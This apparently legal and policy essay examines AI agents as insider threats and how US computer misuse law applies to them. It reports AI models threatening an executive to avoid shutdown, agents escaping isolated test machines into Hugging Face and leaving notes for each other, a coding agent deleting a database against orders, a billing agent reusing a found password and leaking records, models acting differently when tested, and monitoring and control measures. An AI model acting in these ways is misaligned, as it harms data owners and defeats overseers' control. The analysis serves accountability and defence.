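In May, the Pentagon's security agency, DCSA, sent cleared contractors an *Industrial Security Letter* (2026) that sets out what their insider programmes must contain. It requires training for all "cleared employees" and reports of anything that might affect an employee's eligibility for access. It doesn't mention AI. In Britain, the message of NPSA's new guidance is "If you have people, you have insider risk", according to WaterISAC's *UK National Protective Security Authority* (2026).

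In April, six cyber agencies published guidance on AI agents that treats an agent's reach beyond its intended scope as one of several "privilege risks", Claw Times reports. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for developers is still the clearest official text that counts AI models among insiders.

Some practitioners already apply insider-risk thinking to AI agents. Rex Booth, the security chief at SailPoint, told SecureWorld that insiders now include "machine accounts or AI agents operating within the enterprise". Morey Haber of BeyondTrust recommended least privilege, short-lived access and continuous analysis of behaviour for agents as well as people. Both companies sell identity and access management products, so they benefit if customers agree, but the advice is sound.

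### Vetting and monitoring

Martin and Mercer compare the precautions for human and AI insiders in a table and find that most of those used after an insider gets access have a close counterpart. But precautions with the same name can depend on quite different things.

Vetting depends on a person having a past. An employer can check identity, qualifications, criminal records, debts and associates. Even with people, vetting misses a lot. *Our Research*, from SEI, which houses the CERT center, explains that most employees don't join intending harm and the motive tends to develop later, under stress.

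A company can vet a model by reading the developer's account of it, asking about its reputation and testing it, although there is no criminal record to check. An operator can give an agent the same task a thousand times before deciding whether to use it, which no employer can do with a job applicant. Martin and Mercer think a model evaluation might take as little as a day. The results are evidence about every copy of the model, but every copy also shares any flaw the tests missed.

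The main weakness is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Another is that the model may change after the company has approved it. Martin and Mercer observe that a developer can alter part of a commercial AI system without its users knowing, and that upgrades may get less scrutiny than the original. With a human employee, the employer would notice if someone else took their place. The approval of an agent should therefore specify the model version, the instructions and the tools, and should lapse when any of them changes.

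Monitoring carries over to AI agents better. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's documents require agencies to be able to monitor what users do on classified networks, and to let insider teams combine this with personnel files, payroll, travel records and polygraph results. An agent has no payroll file, but its operator can record every request it makes to a tool, a level of surveillance that would be extraordinary for an employee. Mallah wants the logs to include the agent's plans as well as its actions, and he wants monitoring systems that can stop an agent before a person reads the alert, since agents act faster than people respond. An automatic stop could have mattered a great deal in variant A, because the billing agent worked overnight.

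Logs are less useful for explaining why something happened. Booth told SecureWorld that when someone or something uses legitimate credentials, it is "incredibly difficult" to tell malice from a simple mistake or a compromised account. The National Insider Threat Task Force has warned that people can be deceived into serving an adversary, and investigators face much the same problem with a hijacked agent.

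### Separation of duties and deterrence

Separating duties works with people because two employees rarely want to do the same wrong thing at the same time. CISA treats collusion between insiders and an outsider as a special kind of insider threat. Copies of one model can fail together without colluding, so if a company runs a thousand billing agents on one model, the same flaw could affect all of them. Mallah calls this "correlated failure" and warns that the combined risk of a large deployment may be orders of magnitude greater than the risk from one agent.

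Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check each other's work, much as colleagues notice when something seems wrong. Mallah accepts AI supervisors only as a supplement, because an agent that can deceive people may also be able to deceive another model. He would rely first on fixed rules outside the model, since they don't reason and so can't be persuaded. His order of priority seems right for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending customer records to a stranger. A second model is more useful for judgments that no fixed rule can express, such as whether a reply to a customer makes sense.

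Deterrence depends on the insider having something to lose. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's documents require cleared employees to sign an agreement that the agency may monitor them and use what it finds against them in criminal or disciplinary proceedings. Network banners remind them of this. An AI agent has no salary or liberty to lose. Martin and Mercer list decommissioning as the equivalent of disciplinary measures, but punishing one employee is partly meant to deter others who hear about it. A new copy of a model has no information about what happened to the last one unless someone provides it in a prompt or through training.

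Martin and Mercer describe an experiment in which a trading agent used an inside tip although it knew that management disapproved. They remark that most people would realise they should obey management to keep their jobs, but that this is not obvious to a language model. A warning banner might still have some effect on an agent, since the model reads it and models may behave better when they suspect someone is watching. But the banner would then work as an instruction, and the operator would learn little about how the agent behaves without it. Deterrence makes more sense when it targets people, and Martin and Mercer suggest convincing outsiders that any attempt to manipulate an organisation's AI will fail and become public.

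### Signs of grievance and removal of access

Insider programmes rely heavily on early warning signs. DISA cites a report on known US spies in which 80% had shown behaviour of security concern and 25% had been through a life crisis. The New Zealand Security Intelligence Service's *Secure your team* likewise says that past cases share a set of observable behaviours. This evidence comes from people who turned out to be insiders, so it doesn't measure how many loyal colleagues showed the same signs.

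An AI agent has no personal stressors such as divorce or gambling debts, and nobody should search its logs for resentment. In April 2025 Martin and Mercer thought it unlikely that an AI would turn hostile just because its owner was about to decommission it, arguing that current models were not self-aware. Two months later Anthropic published its blackmail experiment, in which models often threatened the executive who planned to shut them down. The result suggests that self-awareness is the wrong thing to look for, because a model can act as a disgruntled employee might whether or not it feels anything, though the experiment doesn't show that the models felt aggrieved.

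The useful warning signs for an agent are mostly facts about its situation, such as a task it can't complete or two instructions that conflict. Martin and Mercer also mention "prompt-rot", where well-meaning developers keep adjusting an agent's instructions until its behaviour changes. Mallah would treat a steady accumulation of credentials, stored memory and knowledge of the organisation as a warning, even if no single action has set off an alert. The notes that OpenAI's agents left each other on the package server would have been worth investigating on this basis.

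According to SEI, employees can become motivated to attack their employer after a period of stress and worrying behaviour that the employer handles badly. With an agent, the equivalent mistake is usually explaining away an early alert, as OpenAI's on-call staff did before the Hugging Face break-in.

Omitting exit procedures looks like a mistake for present-day AI agents. Martin and Mercer include these procedures in their list for people but not in their list for AI, because they find it less plausible that an AI system could keep causing harm after its removal. Removing access does seem easier with software, since the operator can stop an agent at once, without a notice period, and the agent can't take its knowledge to a competitor. But Mallah notes that agents commonly hold broad credentials that never expire and aren't revoked automatically if the agent misbehaves. The agent may also have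 left notes where other agents will read them.

An AI agent can also be harder to remove than a dishonest clerk, because after a company stops one copy, the same model may still be running in many other departments with the same tendencies. The company has to decide whether to withdraw one set of credentials, one kind of task or the model itself, and it can only do this quickly if it knows where all the copies are.

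### Objections to calling an agent an insider

The term "insider threat" may suggest a motive. *Decoding Insider Threat*, from the security training company SANS, finds that most people take it to mean a trusted individual who does harm on purpose, regardless of the official definitions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Insider Threat Policy Equates Leakers, Spies, Terrorists* criticized the 2012 policy for putting three very different groups under one heading. An agent that misread an instruction would have little in common with any of them.

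Advocates of the label can reply that the official definitions had good reason to drop malice, since careless staff also do real damage. NPSA reserves "insider threat" for insiders who intend harm or are likely to cause it, and uses "insider event" for both intentional and unintentional acts. A company could therefore call its agent an insider and the incident an "insider event". This works well in an internal report, but most readers of a press release will still read it as an accusation, and "our agent sent customer records to an outside body" is clearer.

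A more serious objection is that "insider", like "adversary", can draw attention away from the operator's own mistakes, but the label doesn't have to have this effect. Mallah calls agents insiders when describing the threat, but insists that in law they are "instruments, not persons" and that liability falls on the people and organisations that develop, deploy and use them. Insider programmes also give the employer duties. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's documents make the head of each agency ultimately responsible for its programme, so an agency that listed its AI agents as insiders would be more accountable for failing to monitor them.

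Labelling an AI agent an insider could also bring in rules that make sense only for staff. Under the 2011 order, insider programmes must not try to detect or deter disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. The billing agent sent its email as a warning. If a federal employee had sent it, investigators would have to ask whether those laws protected the disclosure. A rule that simply replaced "person" with "entity" throughout would raise the same question about software run by a federal agency.

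It makes sense to apply the precautions to agents without the employment rights, which means writing separate rules for agents instead of changing one word in the old ones. Some privacy protections should remain because an agent's logs contain messages from staff and customers, even though the agent has no privacy of its own. The response should also depend on the cause. For malicious insiders, SANS recommends something like a counter-intelligence programme that begins with background checks, which would be a poor way to prevent mistakes caused by a vague instruction. The billing company's insider team could reasonably lead the investigation because it knows how to investigate harm done with valid credentials, but it would need an engineer who can read the agent's transcript and change its access.

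## Applying United States computer misuse law

A prosecutor needs an offence that Congress has defined, whatever a company's insider team calls the incident. For unwanted access to computers, the main candidate is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), first passed in 1984 and now section 1030 of Title 18, the federal criminal code. The Act also lets some victims sue. Congress had human hackers in mind, so the Act fits badly when an AI agent already had access to what it took, or when no person told the agent to take anything.

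### The elements of the offence

The offence closest to what the billing agent did in the constructed case is § 1030(a)(2). As the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* sets it out, a prosecutor has to prove four things:

1. There is a "whoever", someone the law can punish.
2. That person intentionally accessed a computer. An accidental entry doesn't count.
3. The access was without authorization or exceeded authorized access. People exceed it when they may use a computer but use it to get or change information that they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter".
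4. The person obtained information as a result. The widest category is information from any "protected computer", which means, among other things, one used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce. That takes in almost anything connected to the internet, including computers abroad whose use affects American commerce.

A first offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five in more serious cases, such as when the information is worth more than $5,000.

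A victim who sues under the Act has to prove both a violation and one of several listed harms. For a company, the easiest harm to show is usually a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. "Loss" covers the reasonable cost of responding, assessing the damage and restoring systems, and revenue lost while a service is down. The billing company's $18,000 response is well over the threshold, but the company must still prove that somebody broke the Act. Victims also can't sue under the Act over the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, so they can't use it against a developer merely for designing an agent carelessly.

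### Van Buren and access for a bad purpose

Nathan Van Buren was a police sergeant in Georgia who used the computer in his patrol car to look up a licence plate in exchange for money. His department's policy allowed such searches only for law enforcement purposes, according to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*. A jury convicted him of exceeding authorized access, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison. He appealed to the Supreme Court, arguing that the Act covers people who obtain information their access doesn't extend to, not people who misuse access they have.

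In *Van Buren v. United States*, the Court agreed with Van Buren by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett (2021) accepted that he had "plainly flouted" the policy but held that this did not violate the Act. In the Court's example, quoted by publicdefenders.us, a person violates the Act by taking information from Folder X, which is closed to them, but not by taking information from Folder Y, which they may access, for a forbidden purpose. Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in a passage quoted by Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*, meaning that liability depends on whether the person was allowed access, not on why they used it.

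The government wanted workplace policies that limit the purposes of computer use to count when deciding whether someone had exceeded authorized access, but not when deciding whether they had any authorization at all. According to SCOTUSblog, it never explained why Congress would punish someone for obtaining information with a bad purpose but not for entering the computer with one. Barrett also objected that the government's reading would criminalize a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". Under that reading, an office worker who shopped on a work laptop against company rules might be committing a federal crime. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* explains that guilt would depend on how the employer worded its policy, because much the same rule can be written as a limit on access or as a limit on use.

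This offence will rarely apply to acts within an agent's permissions. In variant A, the billing agent's login opened all 40,000 customer records, so it had authorised access to each of the 12,000 it read. Reading them for a reason unconnected with billing is the same kind of misuse as Van Buren's search. The 300 emails don't change this, because the offence concerns how someone obtains information, not where they send it afterwards. There is also no obvious intruder. The billing company owns the database, so if a court treated the agent's acts as the company's own, the company would have broken into its own computer.

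A written limit also matters less under the CFAA than under the security standards. Van Buren's department had a clear one, but the Supreme Court still reversed his conviction. If the billing company had told its agent to open only the records that a ticket required, the agent's other searches would be unauthorized on the grantor reading of authorization. They probably still wouldn't exceed authorized access under the CFAA, which puts the Act much closer to the control reading.

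Akin Gump points out that the Court didn't explain how a wrongdoer has to get around a gate. A password is plainly a gate, but it is less clear whether a written rule can be one when the person's login opens the folder anyway. An order never to open the payroll folder is more likely to count than an order to use billing records only for billing, because it bars access to the folder instead of limiting how the records are used. But the Court disliked making guilt depend on an employer's choice of words, so it might not accept either order.

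Some systems don't restrict access. *AI Agents and the CFAA*, Orin Kerr's 2026 post for a law blog at the magazine Reason, discusses hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn, a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The court sorted computers into those open to the public, those that require authorization the person has, and those that require authorization the person lacks. The German wiki would fall into the public group if any visitor could edit it. The Australian statistics portal is different because its non-public files look like a closed area inside an open site.

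### Deletion by someone with access

Even after Van Buren, the Act can apply to a database administrator who has access to everything, resigns in a rage and wipes the customer records. A separate offence, § 1030(a)(5)(A), covers anyone who knowingly sends software, commands or other information, or has them sent, and by doing so "intentionally causes damage without authorization" to a protected computer.

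The neighbouring offences, (a)(5)(B) and (a)(5)(C), both require accessing a computer without authorization. Congress left that requirement out of (a)(5)(A), where "without authorization" describes the damage. The natural reading is that someone with full access can violate (a)(5)(A) by doing damage that nobody authorized.

Section 1030(a)(5)(A) probably still covers deletion by someone with access. A defendant could argue that permission to delete is authorization to do damage, since administrators routinely delete things and the system allowed this deletion. The defendant could also appeal to the *rule of lenity*, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. But on that reading, every administrator would be authorized to destroy the company's data. In Van Buren, the Court interpreted the phrase "exceeds authorized access", which this provision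 doesn't contain. The Court's concern about turning ordinary office workers into criminals is also weaker here, because few of them intend to cause damage. The maximum sentence for a first offence is generally ten years if the damage causes a listed harm, such as a $5,000 loss, and one year otherwise.

The deletion by Replit's coding agent meets most of this test. *Damage* means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, and the agent's command removed a production database. Jason Lemkin had told it to change nothing, so the damage was hardly authorized. The missing element is a person who intended the damage. Lemkin was the victim, and nothing suggests that anyone at Replit wanted the data gone. If an employee had told an agent to wipe the database, the case would be easy, because the employee would only be using the agent to send the command.

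The provision is little help with leaks, because the Act's definition of damage leaves out loss of confidentiality. After the billing agent read and emailed the customer records, the company's copies were as accurate and available as before. The provision fits sabotage better, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's substitute data file, if a person was behind it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider AI agents under the CFAA, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The case concerned Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page in the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers,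 which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser then requests the next page from Amazon, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and it repeated this afterwards. Amazon wanted the Assistant to identify itself through the *user-agent string*, a line of text naming the software that is visiting a website, so that Amazon could block it. Perplexity chose not to send a string that revealed the agent. The companies also dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon found a way to block the Assistant.

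Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, and in March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. Amazon easily showed the $5,000 loss because its employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) concludes that a user's permission may not be enough once a website has prohibited the agent. The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction during the appeal.

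On appeal, Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed Amazon's computers. It argued that any intent was the user's. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't navigate a store on its own. The Assistant acts autonomously, on instructions from Perplexity's servers, so Amazon argued that its actions were Perplexity's.

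On August 4, the Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) reasoned that the offence applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". He then considered whether Perplexity had used the tool to access Amazon's computers. Following Van Buren, he took access to mean entering a system or a part of one, and concluded that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The user had accessed the servers with the Assistant's help.

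Smith found support in the rule of lenity and in the risk to shoppers. If Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, a customer who asked the Assistant to buy something might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the crime, and Smith doubted that Congress wanted that. The panel vacated the injunction, adding that Amazon's evidence of harm was weak.

The ruling is narrow. The panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. It addressed the access element but not authorization or loss. It also left open whether a company that exercised more control over its agent might thereby access another company's servers, and whether Perplexity could be liable in tort or under other laws. Amazon can still set terms of service for its own users. Other federal appeals courts are free to disagree with the ruling.

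Amazon petitioned for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" for AI agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on September 10. The lawsuit continues in the trial court, according to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026).

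### Whether an agent can be a "whoever"

To show that "whoever" means a person, Smith cited a dictionary and a definition in 18 U.S.C. § 921. But § 921 opens with "As used in this chapter", which limits its definitions to Chapter 44, on firearms. The CFAA is in Chapter 47, on fraud and false statements, and has its own definition of "person". The general definitions published by the U.S. Government Publishing Office also cover both "person" and "whoever" in any Act of Congress.

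| Definition | Where it applies | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| § 921(a)(1), cited by the court | The firearms chapter | "Person" and "whoever" include individuals, corporations, firms and similar bodies |
| § 1030(e)(12) | The CFAA | "Person" means an individual, firm, corporation, educational or financial institution, governmental entity, or "legal or other entity" |
| 1 U.S.C. § 1 | Any Act of Congress, unless the context indicates otherwise | "Person" and "whoever" include corporations, firms and similar bodies, as well as individuals |

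An inventive lawyer could argue that an AI agent is a person under the CFAA, because the Act's definition of "person" ends in "or other entity" and Shirey's security glossary counts an automated process as a "system entity". The argument would require Congress to have meant "entity" in that sense.

That reading is unlikely to succeed, because courts usually interpret a catch-all phrase in line with the items before it, and everything else on the list is a human being or an organisation. The Act's punishments also make it unlikely, since they are fines, prison and the forfeiture of property, and an AI agent has no money, liberty or property to lose. The general definition leads to the same result, although the word "include" leaves its list open. The panel therefore seems to have reached the right conclusion about the Assistant but relied on the wrong section.

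The correct definitions also make clear that a corporation can be a "whoever", so finding that the agent is a tool doesn't clear the company behind it. The panel ruled for Perplexity because it decided that somebody else had used the tool to gain access, and that part of its reasoning is more open to challenge.

### Who made the access

Amazon relied mainly on Facebook v. Power Ventures, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. During a promotion, it caused messages to go out to users' friends within Facebook, and it continued after Facebook told it by letter to stop. The court held Power Ventures liable. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the holding as allowing a platform to revoke a third party's access even where users have voluntarily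 shared their credentials.

Under that rule, Amazon's warnings to Perplexity look decisive. Smith avoided the rule by observing that the 2016 court had focused its analysis on authorization and assumed, without discussion, that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers. In Perplexity's case, access was in dispute. Smith conceded, however, that the 2016 opinion implied that Power Ventures had entered Facebook's servers. A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service* (2026), offers a more practical distinction. Power Ventures built a competing service, imported people's data into it and used their networks to advertise itself, whereas a Comet user is still just shopping.

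The panel didn't overrule Power Ventures, so a website can still argue that it had revoked the permission of the company behind an agent, if it can prove that the company made the access. The panel's answer to who made the access relies heavily on the route the messages took, which is a weak basis. A hacker who sends commands through a stranger's laptop has surely accessed the target, although only the laptop ever contacts it. The Comet user differs from the stranger in that the user wanted the Assistant to visit Amazon.

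Wu (2026) makes a similar criticism in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, a commentary for a Harvard law journal. More and more agents run on the provider's machines. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, works on its own virtual computer. If architecture determines legality, the same purchase for the same customer could be lawful or criminal depending on where the software runs.

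Wu would ask instead whom the agent was acting for. Courts would presume that an agent carrying out its user's task has the user's rights of access, and a website could rebut the presumption by showing that the provider had used a particular visit for its own purposes. Wu draws this from the law of agency, under which people who act for others have authority only for the job they were given and whatever is incidental to it. In Wu's view, a website that objects to the Assistant is objecting to the customer's choice of tool, and that objection does not bar access any more than the limit on purpose did in Van Buren. The customer's password was still valid even if Perplexity did disguise the Assistant.

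Before the ruling, Kerr also proposed an agency test for people who use someone else's password. Kerr once gave an assistant the password to a Gmail account to collect students' assignments, and the assistant was authorized because they were doing Kerr's work. By contrast, a man who bought a customer's LendingTree password for his own profit was in the same position as someone who had stolen it. Kerr asked, too, whether a login creates a private space with a gate if its main use is to track customers, as it is at many shops. The Ninth Circuit never reached that question.

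Kerr's test makes purpose important again, but it is consistent with Van Buren if a person who borrows a password has only the access rights that come from doing a job for its owner. Van Buren, by contrast, had his own login. So it matters whose credentials an agent used. An agent with its own login is in roughly Van Buren's position, and why it opened a record hardly matters. An agent that borrows an employee's login may lose its authorization as soon as it stops doing what the employee asked.

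The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, prefers the panel's more technical approach. EFF had argued in a brief that users, not Perplexity, access Amazon, and Smith quoted its description of how the browser works. EFF welcomed the result because, in its experience, large companies use the CFAA to bully smaller ones, and developers worry about the law even when they only make tools for others to use. These are good reasons for a narrow law, but they don't explain why a company that chooses an agent's next step has no part in the access.

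Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Goldman is less comfortable with the outcome. Goldman says providers now have to avoid crossing an "undefined and currently invisible line" beyond which a court will treat them as the ones acting. Goldman also asks why the law shouldn't back a website that has stated its wishes as clearly as Amazon did, but accepts that websites will claim more control than they should have.

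All of these proposals deal with an agent that serves its user or its provider, not one that acts for reasons of its own. Under Wu's rule, if a website can't connect an agent's visit to the provider's own objectives, the visit is authorized to the same extent as the user's own would be. A shopping agent that read years of its user's old orders without being asked would therefore be authorized, because the user could have read them, but an agent that entered a stranger's account would not be.

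### California's version of the offence

Amazon also sued under section 502 of California's Penal Code, which applies to a person who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. The state's definition of access is broader than the federal one and includes causing a computer to receive input or process data. Amazon argued that the state law has simpler rules on permission and applies even if no one obtains information.

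These differences could have mattered, because Perplexity arguably causes the input. Its servers choose the next step, the browser carries it out, and Amazon's computers process the request. Smith accepted that California's definition might be broader but held that the two claims "rise and fall together", because liability under the state law also depends on who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that person was the user. Smith didn't explain why only one person can cause an access. A customer who asks for a pair of shoes and a company whose server picks the next link might both have caused it.

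Perplexity might have had a better argument based on Oracle v. Rimini Street, a Ninth Circuit decision that Wu discusses. Rimini downloaded support materials for Oracle's customers with automated tools, a method that Oracle's terms prohibited. The court held that this didn't violate California's law, because the customers were entitled to the materials and Oracle had forbidden only the method.

### The partner's server

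The billing agent's entry into the partner's server, in variant B, is closer to what Congress wrote the CFAA for. The partner had closed that server to both the agent and the billing company. The password the agent found worked, but the agent was not doing any job for the password's owner, so under Kerr's test it counts the same as a stolen one. Wu's presumption doesn't authorize the entry either, since the billing company had no right of access for its agent to inherit. If the agent obtained information there and the partner spent $5,000 on its response, the partner has most of what it needs for a civil claim.

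It is hard to identify a defendant. The agent is a tool, and the developer trained the model but, on these facts, was not involved in this visit. That leaves the billing company, which resembles the Comet user because it deployed the agent and gave it a task. But the Comet user asked the Assistant to go to Amazon, whereas the billing company only asked its agent to resolve tickets. To find that the company *intentionally* accessed the partner's server, a court would need evidence that someone at the company knew what the agent was doing or meant it to happen.

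The break-in at Hugging Face raises the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI's agents used credentials that nobody had given them and downloaded private code, so it is easy to show that their access was unauthorized and that they obtained information. OpenAI had assigned the agents hacking exercises, but on machines supposed to be cut off from the internet.

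## Finding a person or company that can be held responsible

Nothing published by OpenAI or outside investigators suggests that anyone at the company wanted its agents inside Hugging Face. That is a problem for a prosecutor, because most crimes require *mens rea*, a guilty state of mind. American criminal law commonly distinguishes four levels of it. People have *intent* when they want something to happen and *knowledge* when they are practically certain that it will. They are *reckless* when they see a serious risk and take it without good reason, and *negligent* when they miss a risk that a reasonable person would have seen.

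An offence can require one mental state for the access and another for the damage. The CFAA offences that best describe a break-in all require intentional access. In 1986 Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in the offence of obtaining information, so that it wouldn't cover people who open someone else's files by accident. Since the agent can't be the offender, a prosecutor needs to find a person or company that intended the access.

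### People who meant the intrusion

Responsibility is easiest to assign when a user tells an agent to break into a system. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, predicts that courts will treat the agent like any other tool used in a break-in, because the intent is the user's.

A person can also commit a crime through someone who doesn't know the act is criminal, such as a child whom a thief sends to fetch a stranger's wallet. Lawyers call this *innocent agency*. The federal version, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if they or another person did it directly. It fits hijacking well because the outsider who planted the instructions can be guilty even if the agent was entitled to read what it sent and its operator didn't know what was happening.

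But innocent agency applies only when a person with a guilty mind uses another as an instrument. Nobody with a guilty mind directed the billing agent to use the password it had found, so the doctrine doesn't apply.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the instructions are vague. Suppose a sales manager tells a capable agent to get a competitor's unpublished price list, "whatever it takes", and the agent breaks into the competitor's server. Alston & Bird would consider whether unauthorized access was a sufficiently foreseeable result of the instruction. But foreseeability is a test for negligence, and a manager who merely should have foreseen the break-in did not intend it. If the break-in was an obvious consequence of the instruction, a jury may infer that the manager wanted it, and might well do so given the words "whatever it takes".

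*Wilful blindness* narrows the gap a little. In Global-Tech v. SEB, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Alston & Bird suggests that this could apply to a company that deploys powerful agents and deliberately avoids learning how they get their results. A manager who switches off logging after the first odd entry may be wilfully blind, but one who never reads the logs is probably just careless. Even then, the doctrine establishes only knowledge, and the CFAA requires intentional access.

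### What a company knows

Federal courts hold a company responsible for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work, at least partly for its benefit. Because a company has no mind of its own, the courts attribute the employee's intent to it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, applied this reasoning to AI agents at a Senate hearing on September 30. He said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI, the result would read like an indictment containing a confession. Johnson (2026) quotes the remark in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* but notes the obvious difficulty that no human at the companies involved asked for the hacks.

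Ohm's substitution works because a court can attribute employees' states of mind to their employer. Nobody has yet persuaded a court to attribute an AI agent's apparent intentions to a company. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thinks these intentions would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies" (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

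A prosecutor could try to prove what a company knew by combining what several employees knew. In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), a federal appeals court approved this method for a bank that had failed to report large cash withdrawals. If one engineer at the billing company saw that the agent had a new password, and another knew that the password opened the partner's server, a court using this method might treat the company as knowing both facts. Other courts are wary of the method. It is also a poor way to prove intent, because combining the knowledge of employees who each lacked intent doesn't show that the company had it.

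Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that the first company whose agents broke out could say it hadn't known they were capable of it, but that no company can say so after the second, third or fourth incident. Kajunju is right that companies now know about the risk in general. Whether this amounts to knowledge of the next intrusion depends on how specific that knowledge must be.

Britain's AI Security Institute ran an exercise 122 times, and agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, or about 8%. At that rate, an operator would expect a single run to go without incident but could be almost certain of at least one unsanctioned action in another 122, because the chance of none is well under one in ten thousand (assuming the runs are independent). Similarly, a builder who puts up enough skyscrapers can be practically sure that some workers will get hurt, yet under criminal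 law courts don't treat the builder as having injured them knowingly. They look at whether the risk was worth taking and whether the precautions were adequate, which are matters of recklessness and negligence.

A case against a company is much stronger if someone sees the intrusion and lets it continue. Suppose an engineer at the billing company gets an alert that the agent is inside the partner's server, and leaves it running because it seems to be finding useful data. The engineer then knows of the access and wants it to continue. OpenAI's early warnings in May and June don't show that kind of knowledge and intent, because OpenAI says it connected its models with Hugging Face only after the break-in was over.

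### United States v. Morris

The best precedent for software that does more than its maker wanted is the worm that Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released in November 1988. A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Morris wanted to expose weak security and tried to keep the worm inconspicuous. It checked whether a computer already had a copy, but administrators could have blocked it by faking a "yes", so Morris made it copy itself anyway after one in seven "yes" answers. He badly underestimated how often computers would be checked, and the copies piled up until machines at universities and military sites crashed or froze.

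Morris argued that he had not intended the damage his worm caused. In 1991 the federal appeals court in New York upheld his conviction, holding that "intentionally" in the offence as then written applied to the access, not to the resulting damage. He had meant the worm to enter computers he had no right to use, which satisfied the intent requirement. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

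Under *Morris*, a company can't excuse itself by arguing that the software acted without further direction, or that nobody chose the particular victim, since Morris didn't pick his victims one by one either. But somebody must have wanted the software in other people's machines. *Morris* clearly applies to a criminal whose password-stealing agent also crashes a hospital's records system. It doesn't apply to the billing company, because that company only wanted its tickets resolved.

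The test environments are an intermediate case. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted their models to break into practice machines that the companies were entitled to attack. That intent was lawful, unlike that of a gunman who aims at one person and hits another, whose criminal intent the law transfers to the actual victim.

The most awkward example is the exercise in which a fictional target shared its name with a real website. In a sense, the humans had asked for an attack on the site the model entered, but they didn't know it was real. Under Justice Department policy, which Johnson quotes, prosecutors should be ready to prove that a defendant was "aware of the facts that made the defendant's access unauthorized", and a company that thought the target was imaginary wasn't aware of those facts.

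### The argument from recklessness

Some lawyers think the CFAA already covers a company that runs a dangerous test carelessly. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), written for the law firm Ballard Spahr, relies on § 1030(a)(5)(B), which applies to someone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". It suggests that a company could be recklessly disregarding a known risk if it runs a highly capable model on hacking tasks with its safeguards deliberately off and some connection to the internet.

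It very likely could be. The trouble is where the word "recklessly" stands in the offence:

| Offence | State of mind about the access | State of mind about the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, (a)(2) | Intentional | No damage required |
| Sending harmful code or commands, (a)(5)(A) | No access required, but the sending must be knowing | Intentional |
| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Intentional | Reckless |
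| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Intentional | None required |

Recklessness in (a)(5)(B) concerns the damage, and the prosecutor still has to prove that the access was intentional. A company that foolishly risked its agents getting out was reckless about the *access*, and no row of the table covers that kind of recklessness. If the prosecutor could prove that the company intended the access, the recklessness argument would hardly be needed, because (a)(2) would apply as soon as the agents obtained information.

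Cohen and colleagues cite *Morris* and *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, a 2021 case in which a software update from the carmaker caused damage the company hadn't intended. A court found that the owner had adequately alleged intent. But Porsche meant to send the update to those cars, just as Morris meant his worm to spread, so both cases involve intended access that caused unintended damage.

The prosecutor would also have to prove damage by showing that running code on Hugging Face's machines impaired them in some way, because a leak doesn't count as damage under the Act.

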